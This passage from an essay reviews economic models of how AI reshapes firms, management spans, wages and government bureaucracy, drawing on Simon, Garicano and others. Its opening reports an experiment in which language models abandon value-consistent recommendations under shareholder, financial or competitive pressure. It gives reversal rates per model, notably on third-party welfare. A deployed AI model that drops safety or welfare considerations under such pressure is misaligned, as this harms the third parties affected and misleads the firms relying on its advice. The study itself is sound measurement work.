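The main experiment used 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it (A) or stop and find the source (B). In every dilemma, option B fitted the vendors' stated values and option A served some other business aim. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. A reversal means that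 a model chose B at least half the time with neutral wording but chose A more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured B | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

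Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. A company choosing between these vendors is also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how often its AI adviser will reverse on such values.

In a second experiment, the two Llama models ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. Before alignment, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. After alignment, the figures were 28% and 42%. Alignment had changed which group the model favoured, but the weights it gave the groups were about as unequal as before.

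The ranking result is good evidence that a model has its own priorities, but the evidence that alignment narrows managers' options is weaker. Before alignment, Llama chose B only 58% of the time on average in the dilemmas where it favoured B, so a slight nudge was enough to reverse its choice. This may mean that the small model lacked a stable preference, rather than that it was open to either option. The pressures were also poor reasons for some of the choices. A cash crisis does not make contaminated food safer, for example, so a sensible human adviser might not have changed their recommendation either. Because both options were in the prompt, the experiment tested what the models would recommend, not whether they would hide an alternative. All four models were small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

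### Does "rather than" follow?

There is good reason to think that AI moves judgement around, within firms and beyond them. The reorganisation claim goes further and sets this against the replacement of workers. Laid out in steps, the inference is:

1. People can notice, know and work out only a little.
2. Organisations therefore divide decisions among many people.
3. AI makes much of the noticing and working out cheaper.
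4. Organisations will therefore divide decisions differently.
5. AI therefore reorganises work rather than replacing workers.

The reasoning is sound up to step 4, provided that firms respond to the lower cost, but step 5 does not follow. Simon's theory of organisations does not include wages, the price of machines or the amount of work to be done, so it cannot imply that a firm will need as many people as before. It even suggests a reason to expect fewer. An insurer needs many clerks partly because each can read only so many files, which no longer applies if software reads them all.

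Farrell and colleagues do not draw the inference either. They expect large models to complement some human work and automate other tasks that only people could do before. They recall that earlier technologies displaced clerks, typists and human "computers", and they call the worry about today's knowledge workers obvious. They insist instead on the contrast between a social technology and an intelligent agent.

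A defender's best reply is that the number of jobs depends on who holds the judgement. In the insurance example, the handlers spend 50 hours reading files and 175 hours checking 300 claims. After the director takes over the decision, they check 100 claims in 58 hours, so their work falls by 74%. If the two valuations are swapped, so that the handlers care about customers' patience and the director does not, the same software still moves the decision to the director, but the handlers' work rises from 108 hours to 175. An economist who knew only that AI had taken over the reading would have predicted a saving of 50 hours in both cases.

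The example also shows how to measure the strong form of the claim. In the original case, automating the reading saves 50 hours and moving the judgement saves another 117, so reorganisation has the larger effect. Because that effect is to remove work, a defender who argues this way can still claim that reorganisation matters more than automating tasks, but not that it happens instead of job losses. The numbers are invented, and field evidence is needed to establish whether real firms show the same pattern.

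Another defence is that people will always have to make the trade-offs. Farrell and Shalizi argue that no optimisation can settle a conflict between goals that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed immediately and stimulating the economy. Even if they are right, and firms never leave such choices to a machine, firms need not employ many people to make them, since one director can set the fraud limit for a million claims as easily as for a thousand.

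A defender might finally argue from history that markets and bureaucracies put some people out of work but are better known for changing who held power over whom. This comparison is fair only if most of the displaced workers found other jobs, and the defender would have to draw on the task-replacement model to explain when that happens.

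## Models in which AI changes who handles which problems

Since 2000 some economists have built models that include both managers, whom most task-replacement models leave out, and wages. Like Simon, they assume that people have limited knowledge, but his theory of organisations leaves out wages. Their models calculate how firms divide problems among people with limited knowledge and what each person earns, so the same model can describe both how a firm reorganises and how a worker loses a job.

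### Why experts wait for the hard cases

The Spanish economist Luis Garicano set out the basic model in "Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production" (2000). In the model, production means solving problems, some harder than others. Workers can learn to solve more of them, which takes effort, or ask someone who knows more, which takes up that person's time. Firms often do best with a knowledge hierarchy, in which workers solve the common problems and pass the rest up to people who know more, so that only a few people have to learn about the rare ones.

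The model gives an exact span of control, the number of workers that one manager can supervise. Let z be a worker's knowledge, F(z) the share of problems that this knowledge can solve, and h the time a manager needs to answer one question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. While n workers attempt one problem each, they send the manager n × (1 − F(z)) questions. These fill the manager's time when

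n × h × (1 − F(z)) = 1, so n = 1 / (h × (1 − F(z))).

With h = 0.5, a manager can answer two questions in the time a handler takes to work through one claim. If handlers pass up 20% of their claims, ten handlers produce two questions in that time, so the span is 10 handlers per manager. If training cuts the share to 10%, the span rises to 20. The same ten-point improvement has less effect when handlers know little. Raising the share of claims they can solve from 50% to 60% increases the span only from four to five.

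In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, the number of people at each level of a firm is the product of the spans above it. A firm with spans of ten has one director, ten managers, 100 supervisors and 1,000 handlers. If each supervisor could manage 20 handlers, the same 1,000 handlers would need 50 supervisors, who would need five managers. The firm would have 56 people above the handlers instead of 111.

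### Cheaper knowledge and cheaper communication

In Garicano's model, a technology that makes it easier to know the answer has the opposite effect on who decides from one that makes it easier to ask for it. If an insurer's handlers can settle 80% of claims, the insurer can either train every handler to settle the rest or train a specialist, who earns $60,000 a year, to answer the handlers' questions.

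| Yearly cost of learning the rare claims | Time per question (h) | Handlers per specialist | Cost per handler if all learn | Cost per handler with a specialist | Who settles rare claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.5 | 10 | $10,000 | $7,000 | Specialist |
| $5,000 | 0.5 | 10 | $5,000 | $6,500 | Handlers |
| $5,000 | 0.25 | 20 | $5,000 | $3,250 | Specialist |

When learning becomes easier, handlers deal with the rare claims themselves, but those claims go back to the specialists when communication becomes easier, because each specialist can then serve twice as many people.

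Bloom, Garicano and colleagues tested this prediction on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (2014). Some of the firms' software gave people information they would otherwise have had to ask for. Plant managers had planning systems that tracked the whole business, and production workers had computer-aided design and manufacturing. Firms with better software of this kind gave people more autonomy, and their managers had more direct reports. Data networks, which make it easier to consult head office, were associated with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers.

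Firms that want central control might buy more networks, which would produce the same pattern. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used differences in telephone and data costs caused by national regulation, which no single firm controls, and the findings held. The findings also suggest that earlier research on computers and centralisation was so inconsistent because "computers" covered technologies with opposite effects. LLMs could have either effect, since a handler can ask one about an unusual policy instead of asking a specialist, and the director can ask one to summarise every handler's files.

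### AI that does the work and AI that gives advice

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added a technology that solves problems itself, which planning software and data networks do not. In their model, knowledge runs from 0 to 1, and a person with knowledge 0.7 can solve 70% of problems. People choose whichever role pays them best. Workers attempt problems and ask for help when they get stuck, solvers help them, and independent producers work alone. Before AI, the less knowledgeable people become workers and the more knowledgeable become solvers. The best workers pair up with the best solvers because these workers ask few questions, so the solver's knowledge can be applied to more problems.

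In this model, AI is computing power that acts like a person with a fixed amount of knowledge, and any firm can rent copies of it. There are more copies than people could work with, but more problems than people and AI together can attempt. "Basic" AI has the same knowledge as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and "advanced" AI has the same knowledge as someone who was a solver. Autonomous AI can both attempt problems and give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice.

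The table shows their main example, in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h = 0.5. Basic AI can solve 42.5% of problems and advanced AI can solve 85%. Pay and output are measured in solved problems.

| | Before AI | Basic, autonomous | Advanced, autonomous | Basic, advice only | Advanced, advice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are solvers | 24% | 47% | 15% | 19% | 2% |
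| Pay of the least knowledgeable | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Pay of the most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |
| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Output of the largest firm | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 112 |

Basic autonomous AI serves as cheap labour. Firms want more solvers to supervise it, so the better human workers become solvers, and the share of solvers nearly doubles. Firms become smaller because this AI gets stuck so often that one person can supervise only three or four copies. The most knowledgeable solvers move to AI teams, where they earn more.

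The people who remain workers lose those solvers. Before AI, a worker at the bottom had help from a solver who could answer 76% of problems, and the worker kept a little under half of the value. With AI, the worker's solver is someone recently promoted who can answer only 53%, and the worker keeps half. The slightly larger share doesn't make up for the worse help, so the worker's pay falls by a quarter.

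Advanced autonomous AI moves people in the opposite direction. It is a cheap adviser, so the weaker solvers lose that role and become workers. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can now ask an AI that solves 85% of problems. The most knowledgeable gain too, because they can supervise AI workers that seldom get stuck. The largest firm consists of one person and about 13 AI agents. In a longer version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) describe this arrangement with a borrowed phrase, "scale without mass". People in the middle lose. Someone who can solve exactly 85% of problems used to earn 1.00 and now earns 0.85, the price of renting an AI with the same knowledge.

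If AI may only advise, much of the computing power goes unused, so advice is free and the people who use it keep the whole benefit. The least knowledgeable do better than in any other case. The most knowledgeable earn less than with autonomous AI, because they have no AI workers to supervise and may have to compete with free advice. With advanced AI, only 2% of people are still solvers, and they help workers who can already solve nearly everything. This explains the strange firm of 112 people in the table.

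Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is always higher when AI is autonomous than when it only advises, and they present the choice as a trade-off between output and equality. In their example, people as a group can earn less when AI is autonomous. With advanced AI, average pay is 0.87 if AI only advises and 0.71 if it is autonomous, because the owners of computing power receive the rest. With basic AI, average pay is higher if AI is autonomous. Most experiments in which AI helped the least skilled people most tested advisory tools, so they are poor evidence about agents that do the whole job.

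As autonomous AI progresses from basic to advanced, the share of people who are solvers rises from 24% to 47% and then drops to 15%. This matters for anyone choosing a career, because people who become solvers may not remain solvers. The most knowledgeable people keep their gains until AI can solve every problem, and then they lose too.

The same AI can also be basic in one country and advanced in another. In the example, a person needs to solve 76% of problems to be a solver. If communication were worse, with h = 0.7, each solver could serve fewer workers, so the economy would need more solvers and the threshold would fall to 68%. An AI that solves 70% would move people into advisory work in the first economy and into routine work in the second. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Talamàs (2026) reports a related result from later work with Ide, that basic AI reduces the offshoring of knowledge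 work and more sophisticated AI increases it.

### Mistakes, residual decisions and training

Ide and Talamàs assume that an AI agent either solves a problem or passes it on. An LLM can also give a wrong answer that looks right, and only someone who knows the subject will notice. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds the work of checking to Garicano's model. If AI takes over the workers' tasks, the firm hires fewer workers but wants them to know more, because they have to catch the errors and because every case they pass to an expert takes the expert's time. If AI instead assists the workers, or assists or replaces the experts who advise them, the firm can hire workers who know less.

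In all four arrangements, the span of control first falls and then rises as AI improves. An insurer with 20 handlers and two experts might need only 12 handlers once AI does enough of the routine work. The experts still receive the same difficult claims, so the span falls from ten handlers per expert to six. If the remaining handlers later learn to settle more of those claims themselves, one expert may be enough, and the span rises to 12. Xu and colleagues warn firms not to remove layers of management too early, because demand for experts may hold steady or rise before it falls.

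How far the span can eventually rise is the subject of Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*. Let c be the share of a manager's time that each worker takes up, so that the span is 1/c. AI reduces the routine part of that time but leaves a floor, f, for important decisions whose alternatives the firm can't cheaply try out first. If K is the amount of AI and γ its effectiveness,

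c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK),

where c₀ is the time per worker without AI. Take a manager who starts with ten workers, so c₀ = 0.1. If AI removes nine-tenths of the routine part, the span rises to 100 with no floor but only to 36 with a floor of 0.02. If AI removes 99% of it, the spans are 1,000 and 48. However good the AI becomes, the second manager never supervises more than 50 people.

Farach assumes the floor, f, and does not measure it. Much of the dispute about judgement is about this assumption, because anyone who thinks people will always have to make certain decisions for each worker or project believes that f is above zero. Quick trials could lower f. An insurer, for example, can test two fraud limits on last year's claims in an afternoon, but an editor has to decide whether to publish a contested story before seeing the consequences.

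Experts must also learn their trade from someone. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models novices who work for experts in exchange for tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down. Because wages cannot fall below zero, novices can offer only their work in return. The paper finds that automating entry-level tasks can slow the transfer of knowledge even if the number of entry-level jobs does not fall. An insurer could therefore keep hiring junior adjusters and still run short of experienced ones if software did the work from which juniors used to learn.

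### How much of Simon remains

In a survey with Andrea Prat, Garicano described organisations as responses to the cognitive costs of their members. This fits Simon's view of organisations, but these models depart from his account of how decisions are made. The people in them know little about the problems they face, yet their firms, like those in Demirer and colleagues' model, have all the information they need to choose the best arrangement immediately.

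Without that foresight, the span formula is much less helpful. Suppose an insurer expects new software to cut referrals from handlers to experts to 10% of claims, and assigns each expert 20 handlers. If the true share is 15%, each expert receives three questions in the time it takes to answer two. The right span was 13, but the insurer will probably discover its mistake from a growing backlog of questions. A satisficing firm would hire more experts when the delays became unacceptable, and might stop at a span of 15 once customers stopped complaining.

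Garicano's basic model has no such pile. Roy Radner (1993) and Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) came closer to Simon on this point by modelling firms as networks of people who take time to process information. If one addition takes a minute, one clerk needs about 1,000 minutes to total 1,000 claims. If ten clerks total 100 claims each and one of them then adds the ten subtotals, the job takes about 110 minutes. Even with unlimited clerks adding the figures in pairs, it takes ten rounds. Adding people or AI agents shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it, and the reports they send each other can overload whoever combines the results.

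The models depart further from Simon on goals. In these models, every problem has a right answer and everyone wants it solved. Nobody has to decide how much fraud to tolerate or supplies another person with a decision premise. Workers pass up the whole problem rather than a summary of it, so there is no uncertainty absorption either. When decisions "move up" in Garicano's model, a more knowledgeable person solves the problem, whereas the insurance director took a choice away from the handlers because they valued customers' patience differently.

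An economist can reply that a model may predict well even if nobody does the calculations in it. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues partly supports this defence, because firms differed in the predicted direction, whatever their managers were thinking. It does not support effect sizes such as those in the tables.

### Replacement and reorganisation in one model

In Ide and Talamàs's example, basic autonomous AI moves about a third of all people out of the role of worker. 23% of the population become solvers and 11% start working alone. AI replaces these people in their old work, and in doing so changes which problems they handle and whom they answer to.

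Nobody becomes unemployed in Ide and Talamàs's model because it assumes there are always more problems than people and AI can attempt. If computing power instead outstrips the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than AI loses their job, and that may be most workers. AI attempts every problem first, and the people who know more than it does handle the ones it cannot solve. An organisation with AI at the bottom and experts at the top is therefore compatible with both full employment and mass unemployment.

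A newer model, in *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), divides any change in wages into two effects. The technology effect is the change in a person's value to existing firms, and the reorganisation effect follows when firms change their size and membership. The paper shows that the second effect can reverse the first. A worker whose skill loses value in existing firms may still earn more if new firms combine that skill with something else, and one whose skill gains value in existing firms may earn less after firms reorganise.

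Their example without AI gives a sense of how much it is worth to combine people with different skills. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores on the two skills, which gives more weight to the lower score. A firm of coders has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. Coders' pay rises from 1.49 in the first firm to 4.13 in the second, although their skills are the same. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would be more competent than any one of these people, but if it coordinated no better than they do, a firm of its copies would be less competent than the mixed firm.

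Coordination has a separate effect in the model, because it determines how large a firm can usefully become. If y measures how well a firm's members coordinate, output per worker peaks at a size of

1.75 / (1 − y) − 1.

At y = 0.75, the value for coders and writers, the best team size is six people. At 0.95 it would be 34, and at 1 or above there is no limit. A coordinator who scores only 1 at both coding and writing still earns 2.41, more than a coder in an all-coder firm, because they make it worthwhile for a team to grow from six to seven.

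Imas and colleagues give reasons why AI agents might one day pass the threshold of 1. Copies of one model can hand over work without summarising it and can all pursue the same objective. Large firms made up mostly of AI could then undercut human ones, and employment could fall suddenly instead of gradually. They consider today's AI agents poor at coordinating, and cite benchmark tests in which teams of LLM agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks.

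## The case that AI removes the limits that made organisations necessary

The models of firms described so far all leave something scarce, such as an expert's time or a team's ability to coordinate. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, consider what would happen to government if thinking were no longer scarce. They define AGI as AI that does as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks, and they advise governments to prepare for something close to it within a decade.

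### Government agencies without officials

Bullock and his co-authors start from Simon's account of why an agency divides its decisions among many officials. If one machine could read every file and compare every option, the agency would no longer need to divide the work that way.

They describe two possible replacements. One is a "single, vast, AGI system" that copies itself to do many tasks at once. Because the copies share information directly, fewer decisions would depend on somebody's summary. The other keeps the fixed offices and ranks of the sociologist Max Weber's ideal type of bureaucracy, but puts an AGI agent in each post. These agents would work faster than people and treat similar cases more consistently.

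American tax audits show why this might be an improvement. The tax agency's software automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough to check with fixed rules. Partly as a result, the agency audits Black single mothers at a high rate. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to excuse minor discrepancies and to handle the complicated returns of the rich.

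Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that citizens might be unable to find out why a system refused them, and that nobody can punish an AI as they would punish an official. A model that many agencies share could repeat one mistake in all of them. Control could also pass to the few people who direct the system. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly balanced in power. AGI could make the state too strong or, in private hands, leave it too weak to govern.

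Even accurate enforcement could be oppressive. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. The law forbids this, but police officers usually ignore it. If monitoring cost almost nothing, a government could enforce every rule that strictly. For reasons like this, Bullock and colleagues recommend that human administrators stay involved.

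Bullock and colleagues' argument needs more than Simon's premise. If limits on thought are one reason for bureaucracy, removing them leaves any other reasons in place. They cite a field study of a tax department whose AI model correctly identified sham companies, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results. They could reply that AGI would do the follow-up too, but it would then need the legal power to act against the companies.

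### Goals with no common measure

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi object that this argument uses only part of Simon's theory. Simon also wrote about officials who must pursue goals that nobody can measure on one scale. With Donald Smithburg and Victor Thompson, he described the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the Second World War and had to balance military needs against civilian ones.

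Suppose the board has a fixed amount of steel and four plans for using it:

| Plan | Ships | Tractors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 30 |
| C | 7 | 25 |
| D | 5 | 40 |

A computer can reject plan C because plan B yields more of both. Choosing among the other three requires knowing how many tractors a ship is worth. Plan A is best if a ship is worth more than 5 tractors, plan D if it is worth less than about 3.3, and plan B if it is in between. More computing power would help the board find better plans, but it would not reveal the exchange rate.

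The board's chairman could simply announce a rate. Farrell and Shalizi answer that such conflicts arise at every level of an organisation, and that officials keep revising their goals and methods as they work. An official who gives copper to a radio factory and not to a hospital has made a small version of the board's choice, perhaps in circumstances the chairman never imagined. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that most coordination in government came from officials adjusting to one another rather than from orders at the top. On this view, even a machine that carried out the leader's wishes perfectly would have to make many choices on which the leader had no preference.

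This is a good answer to anyone who expects AGI to find the correct balance. Bullock and colleagues concede much of it when they write that AGI agents "may lack the ethical nuance required to address competing societal values". But the argument doesn't show that people must make the choices, since the board's officials had no formula either. An AI system could satisfice as they did, by setting a minimum for ships and another for tractors and accepting the first plan that met both.

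Farrell and Shalizi add that an LLM will balance two goals if asked, but there is no general way to measure how well it has done so, and therefore no reliable way to make it do better. The same is true of human officials, but voters can remove a government whose choices they dislike. The objection is therefore a reason for people to keep authority over such choices, but a bureaucracy under their authority might still employ very few people.

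### Hayek and the knowledge of the person on the spot

Economists have long argued over the same limits. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist planner could not allocate resources efficiently, because without private ownership there would be no real prices for machinery and other capital goods. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices and production targets itself. Hayek's answer in 1945, known as the knowledge problem, was that the facts the board needs are scattered among millions of people and can never all reach a single mind. Many of these facts are local and soon out of date, such as which lorry is leaving half empty this afternoon.

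Simon's official has too much to read, whereas Hayek's planner never receives the necessary information, and unlimited computing power would not supply it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both obstacles. It can turn what local people know into data that a firm can store and copy, and it lets headquarters process much more of that data. In their model, a chain's headquarters and its café managers divide the profits. Contracts can't specify everything a good manager should do, so managers work to learn their neighbourhood's tastes only if they expect to gain from it. A manager who owns the café gains more, because the business is still worth something if talks with headquarters fail.

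Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, is how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs all the cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. The model pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join the business. With two cafés, the part of a manager's reward for effort that depends on ownership is

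λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés,

1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them.

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always tries harder when it owns the cafés, so if this condition holds, central ownership is better for the business as a whole. With α = 0.2, for example, λ must exceed 1.6.

The condition assumes that headquarters can acquire local knowledge. If, as in Hayek's case, only the manager can know what the neighbourhood wants, headquarters can't make use of a café without its manager. Owning several cafés then gives headquarters no advantage, and the managers should own them whatever the value of λ.

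Simon's limit enters through K, the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of out of a total of N. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, central ownership is certain to be better if λ is above these values:

| Cafés headquarters can keep track of | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

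The table probably exaggerates how much processing power matters, because headquarters in the model owns either every café or none. A real chain that could keep track of only fifty cafés could own those fifty and leave the rest to their managers.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best examples are older than LLMs. In the 1980s a computer system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central managers began deciding what each shop would stock. These examples show that software can take decisions away from shop managers. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has also risen, from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, but this is weaker evidence because large chains can also win customers through cheaper supplies.

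AI can also give local businesses knowledge that headquarters now holds. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's unwritten know-how, such as how to market food and manage suppliers, is at headquarters, while the manual already describes much of the local work. An independent restaurant with AI could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does. In the model, this raises α, and if α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the λ that guarantees central ownership of two cafés rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but they expect headquarters to keep its advantage where the branches depend heavily on one another.

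### From planning a firm to planning an economy

Walmart plans on an enormous scale, but it buys and sells in markets and can compare its plans with outside prices. A planner for the whole economy would have none. In *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, Davidson (2024) accepts that AI eases bounded rationality in Simon's sense but argues that it cannot make central planning work, because the knowledge problem remains.

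Other opponents of planning argue that more data would not be enough. AIER, an American free-market think tank, argues that planners struggle to generate information, not to calculate with what they already have. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, adds that abolishing the market removes the entrepreneurs whose initiative drives it, and that no AI can replace them. For instance, no record exists of what households will pay for spoiled-food insurance until someone sells it. If one insurer charges $5 a year and another charges $20, their sales create that record.

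A planner could also experiment by having AI agents open trial shops and compare the results. This would partly answer AIER's objection. But in a market, the owner of a failing trial loses money and so has a strong reason to stop, and a rival can try an idea that everyone else has rejected. A planner who wanted those advantages would have to let many independent agents risk their own resources, which would make the plan look a lot like a market. Davidson's conclusion is therefore convincing for whole economies, but less so for firms, which can plan more of their own activity as long as markets surround them.

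Heavy use of AI might also reduce the supply of new knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who study their own problems also add to what everyone knows. If AI agents give them good enough answers, they study less, and in the worst case useful general knowledge gradually disappears. A café chain could face a small version of this problem, because the data it took from its managers will go out of date and managers who only follow instructions have little reason to learn what has changed. The model shows that such a collapse is possible, but not that it is happening.

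### Larger firms or more markets

Other scholars expect AI to weaken firms. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase used transaction costs, the costs of using a market, to explain why firms exist. A buyer has to learn the prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. A firm can sometimes avoid these costs by hiring an employee. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do the buyer's tasks very cheaply. They therefore expect large changes in what firms make for themselves and what they buy.

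Suppose an insurer needs someone to inspect a damaged kitchen. Its own inspector costs $100, made up of $70 for the visit and $30 for supervision. An outside inspector charges $60, but finding one, agreeing terms and checking the report adds $50, so the insurer uses its own. If AI cuts that $50 to $20, the outside inspector costs $80 in total and the insurer hires one. But if AI also cuts supervision from $30 to $5, the insurer's own inspector costs $75 and keeps the job. Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm, so their effect on firms depends on which changes more.

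Mahroum (2025), in *Will AI Kill the Firm?*, goes further, drawing on the economist Oliver Williamson's view that firms exist because people cannot foresee every contingency and sometimes take advantage of one another. If AI can foresee contingencies and software can enforce agreements, partners need no manager to settle disputes. Mahroum imagines a climate analyst in Nairobi, a designer in Lisbon and a developer in Singapore who work together for a month, each with a set of AI agents, and then move on to other projects.

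Such agreements may stay incomplete, however capable the software is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI agents increase the number of things that can happen, because each agent has to allow for what the others might do. Mahroum concedes that hierarchies may still suit heavily regulated industries and investments that take many years to pay off. Insurance is heavily regulated, and insurers must keep enough money to pay claims long after the people who sold the policies have left.

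Cheap agents can make markets harder to use, too. If everyone has an agent that writes job applications, employers receive far more applications than they can read. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some sellers to respond to well-informed agents by making their prices harder to compare. Both effects restore some of the transaction costs that the agents removed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig start from the same premise as Mahroum, that AI eases human limits, but they expect larger firms while he expects looser ones. Simon's theory, which does not include prices, does not show which outcome is more likely.

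### Limits on machines

In one sense machines can't escape Simon's limits, though the argument so far has mostly granted that they can. No computer can examine every option in a complex problem. Simon estimated that there are 10²⁴ ways to play eight moves a side in chess, which implies that each further move a side multiplies the number by about 1,000. A computer a million times faster could therefore search only two more moves a side if it examined everything. Strong chess programs ignore most of the possibilities, as Simon's did.

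AI agents can also read only a limited amount at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig wrote in 2025 that the largest models could take in up to a couple of thousand pages. If a storm produced 1,000 insurance claims of 20 pages each, ten agents could read 2,000 pages apiece and report to an eleventh, which would depend on their summaries just as the claims manager depended on the analyst's. A context window ten times as large would let one agent read all the claims, but it would again be too small if the insurer wanted to compare this storm with twenty others.

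Some designers respond by copying bureaucracy. *Artificial Organisations* recommends dividing information among agents and having some check the others' work. But dividing the work does not always help. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite 2025 research in which teams of LLM agents often failed to beat a single strong agent and sometimes did worse. When one agent can take in the whole task, those results favour Bullock and colleagues' first design, the single system, over their second, in which AI fills the posts.

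Long chains of reasoning create another difficulty. Farrell and Shalizi cite *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), in which Alexander Hägele and colleagues divide a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains after averaging many attempts at the same task, and variance is the scatter among the attempts. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

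Suppose the true fraud rate is 5%. One model answers 7% every time, so its bias is 2 points and its variance and incoherence are both zero. Another answers 3% half the time and 7% the other half, so its average is correct, its variance is 4 and its incoherence is 100%. Both models have a mean squared error of 4. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, and that larger models were sometimes more incoherent than smaller ones.

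Incoherence here is the share of a model's errors that vary from run to run, not the number of errors, so a model could become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes. An insurer could also reduce these errors by running the model ten times and averaging the answers, though this would not help with a model that makes the same error every time. When the answer is a decision to pay or refuse, the insurer would take a vote across the runs, in effect setting up a committee. Incoherent models would therefore need some organisation, for reasons Simon would have recognised.

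### What the proofs of 2026 show about new problems

Farrell and Shalizi expect statistical models to do badly with unusual cases and with "anything genuinely novel". They expect any AGI that descends from current technology to have the same weakness.

This is wrong as a claim about everything new. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that he had found it with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

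Alpöge guided the approach at first, but people contributed less to a result from October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that computers need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether any setting of many on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm, and a Claude model had found the core of that algorithm with no human input. Nobody had written either argument before, so no model could have copied them from its training text.

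A narrower claim still holds. A low success rate is tolerable for proofs because a computer can check them. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 0.1% chance of being right. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, about five of the 5,000 answers would still be right, but nobody could tell which. The recent proofs may not have come from blind repetition like this, but checking helps any search method.

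A welfare office has no such checker. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who argue that a human official uses an odd case to refine the meaning of a policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training. The contrast is now weaker, because current AI agents can reason about an odd case at length. But when an agent decides that a man who lives in his car is a resident of the city, whether the decision was right depends on what the policy is for, which is again a question about goals with no common measure.

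### Whether thinking is information processing

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study strategy and operations, raise a deeper objection in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). Simon, like Bullock and colleagues, treats the mind as an information processor, so more capacity should mean better thinking. Felin and Holweg argue that people think by forming theories about causes, including theories that contradict existing data, and then running experiments to produce new data. They regard AI as backward-looking because it predicts from what people have already recorded.

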